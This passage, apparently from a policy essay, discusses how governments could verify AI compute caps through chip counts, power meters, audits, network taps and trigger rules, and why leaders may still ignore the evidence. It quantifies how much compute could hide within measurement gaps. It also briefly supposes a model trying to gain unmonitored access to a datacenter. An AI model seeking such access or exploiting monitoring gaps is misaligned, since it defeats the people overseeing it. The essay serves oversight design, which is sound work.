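| Errors in the companies' reports | 6%, or 12,000 chips | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Chips that a state has hidden elsewhere | Median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| Research that needs few chips | Unknown | No useful figure |

The rows can't simply be added, because a secret job that a company logged as customer work might count towards both of the first two rows, and the third covers a whole country under a treaty. The hidden chips amount to 750 times the gap at one campus, but there would be many campuses. If every monitored site in the world left 1% unexplained, the total would be about as large as the hidden stock, though thousands of separate gaps would be much harder to combine into one project.

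The comparison suggests that auditors from the home government would gain most by checking how companies classify their work. Halving the classification error on this campus would reduce what could go unseen by the equivalent of 6,000 chips, compared with only 1,000 for halving the unexplained compute. A treaty partner would probably do better to spend additional money on tracing shipments than on a more accurate meter at Abilene.

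### How close the equipment is

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that Plan A's monitoring technology needed one to two more years, which would make it ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, which leaves some room for delay.

Amodo Design's status report, which grades the 17 engineering tasks needed for Plan A's approach of network taps and re-running, gives less reason for optimism. According to the *Fides* documentation, four tasks were active, six had not started, seven were not on track, and one, memory wipes, had an uncertain outlook. These add up to 18, so the documentation probably counts one task twice. Even so, at least 12 of the 17 had not started or were not on track.

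Some tasks had not started, including work on new types of tap and on software that makes inference reproducible. Six tasks are entirely physical, such as installing taps, shielding equipment and guarding the site. These may take the longest, because a crew can't refit a working datacenter as quickly as programmers can test new software, which can take just an afternoon.

Governments also have to tell engineers what to prove. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* notes that some tools can check several rules while others suit only one, and asks companies and governments which claims matter most. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment for existing datacenters and is also meant to find out whether researchers agree on the threats and objectives. Building a fully verifiable datacenter is still a recommendation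 in IFP's plan.

A pilot that a home government could use to check inference therefore seems plausible in one to two years. That timeline looks optimistic for equipment that is deployed on hundreds of thousands of chips and that a hostile state has had every chance to attack. Training checks will probably come later still.

### What auditors could do in the meantime

Dean and Larsen's example cap would start in January 2027, before any of this equipment could be ready, so the first auditors would have to rely on counts, electricity meters, documents and interviews. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work beside company staff, question them and examine the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This is convincing for a run on 20,000 chips, which dozens of people would know about, but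 much less so for an experiment on 512 chips that looks like all the others.

Simple verification methods work best when the rules are also simple. The AI Futures Project thinks that the US government could order a temporary pause with almost no preparation by requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers or leave it idle. Auditors could seal the idle racks and check that their meters read zero. For the racks in use, they would depend largely on records and on staff willing to report a violation.

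A complete shutdown is easier to check than any rule about use. While company A's building draws 200 megawatts, a 5% uncertainty could hide 5,000 chips. With the chips off, the building should draw only what its lights, pumps and ordinary servers need. If the auditors could account for all but 1 megawatt of the power still being drawn, at most about 500 chips could still be running. But stopping all of A's chips would cost about $7.2 million a day, so governments would probably save a complete shutdown for an emergency or shut down one research hall at a time.

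Until the taps arrive, a government could also set limits with wide margins. It might allow 15% for capabilities research when it could tolerate 25%, and narrow the margin as the evidence improved. Companies would face tighter limits because of the auditors' uncertainty, which might make them more willing to let the engineers in.

### When those in charge ignore the evidence

Better evidence may not change what leaders do. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Plan A's authors gave individual estimates of only 3% to 15% for the chance that it happens. Their examples of how it could fail include regulators who defer to companies and leaders who decide to race ahead despite the warnings. JPMorgan's examiners received notices that the bank had broken its risk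 limits but did not investigate.

Ambiguous evidence makes it easier to do nothing. The estimate of hidden chips covers what China could obtain without leaving unambiguous proof, so American officials might well have satellite images or an informant's report and still disagree about what they meant. Officials could call the same evidence weak or conclusive depending on whether they wanted to preserve the treaty or leave it.

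One option is to decide how to respond to an incident before anyone knows whom the response will affect. The AI Futures Project wants companies to write contingency plans for events such as a model trying to gain unmonitored access to a datacenter, and to name a person with the authority to take the model out of use. Outside assessors would then judge whether each company was likely to follow its plan.

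A government could do something similar with the chip-hour account. It could require new training runs to stop whenever a company's unexplained compute exceeded 2% in two successive accounts, unless the regulator published a signed waiver. Someone would then have to act, and take responsibility, to ignore the evidence. If an honest company exceeded 2% by chance in one account out of 20, it would do so twice in a row about once in 16 years. If one account were enough to trigger the rule, the same company would have to stop new runs more than once a year, and officials would soon sign waivers without reading them.

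Publishing the figures also makes them harder to suppress. Dean and Larsen hope verified reports will let companies show competitors and the public that they are slowing down, which could encourage others to follow. A competitor that had accepted a cap would have a strong interest in any sign that a neighbouring company had not accepted one.

None of this can force a government to stay in a treaty. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The United States withdrew in 2018 even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Friedman is right that monitoring can't create political will. But officials who want to act need evidence they can defend to their courts, allies and voters, and it would be too late to start collecting it after a crisis began.
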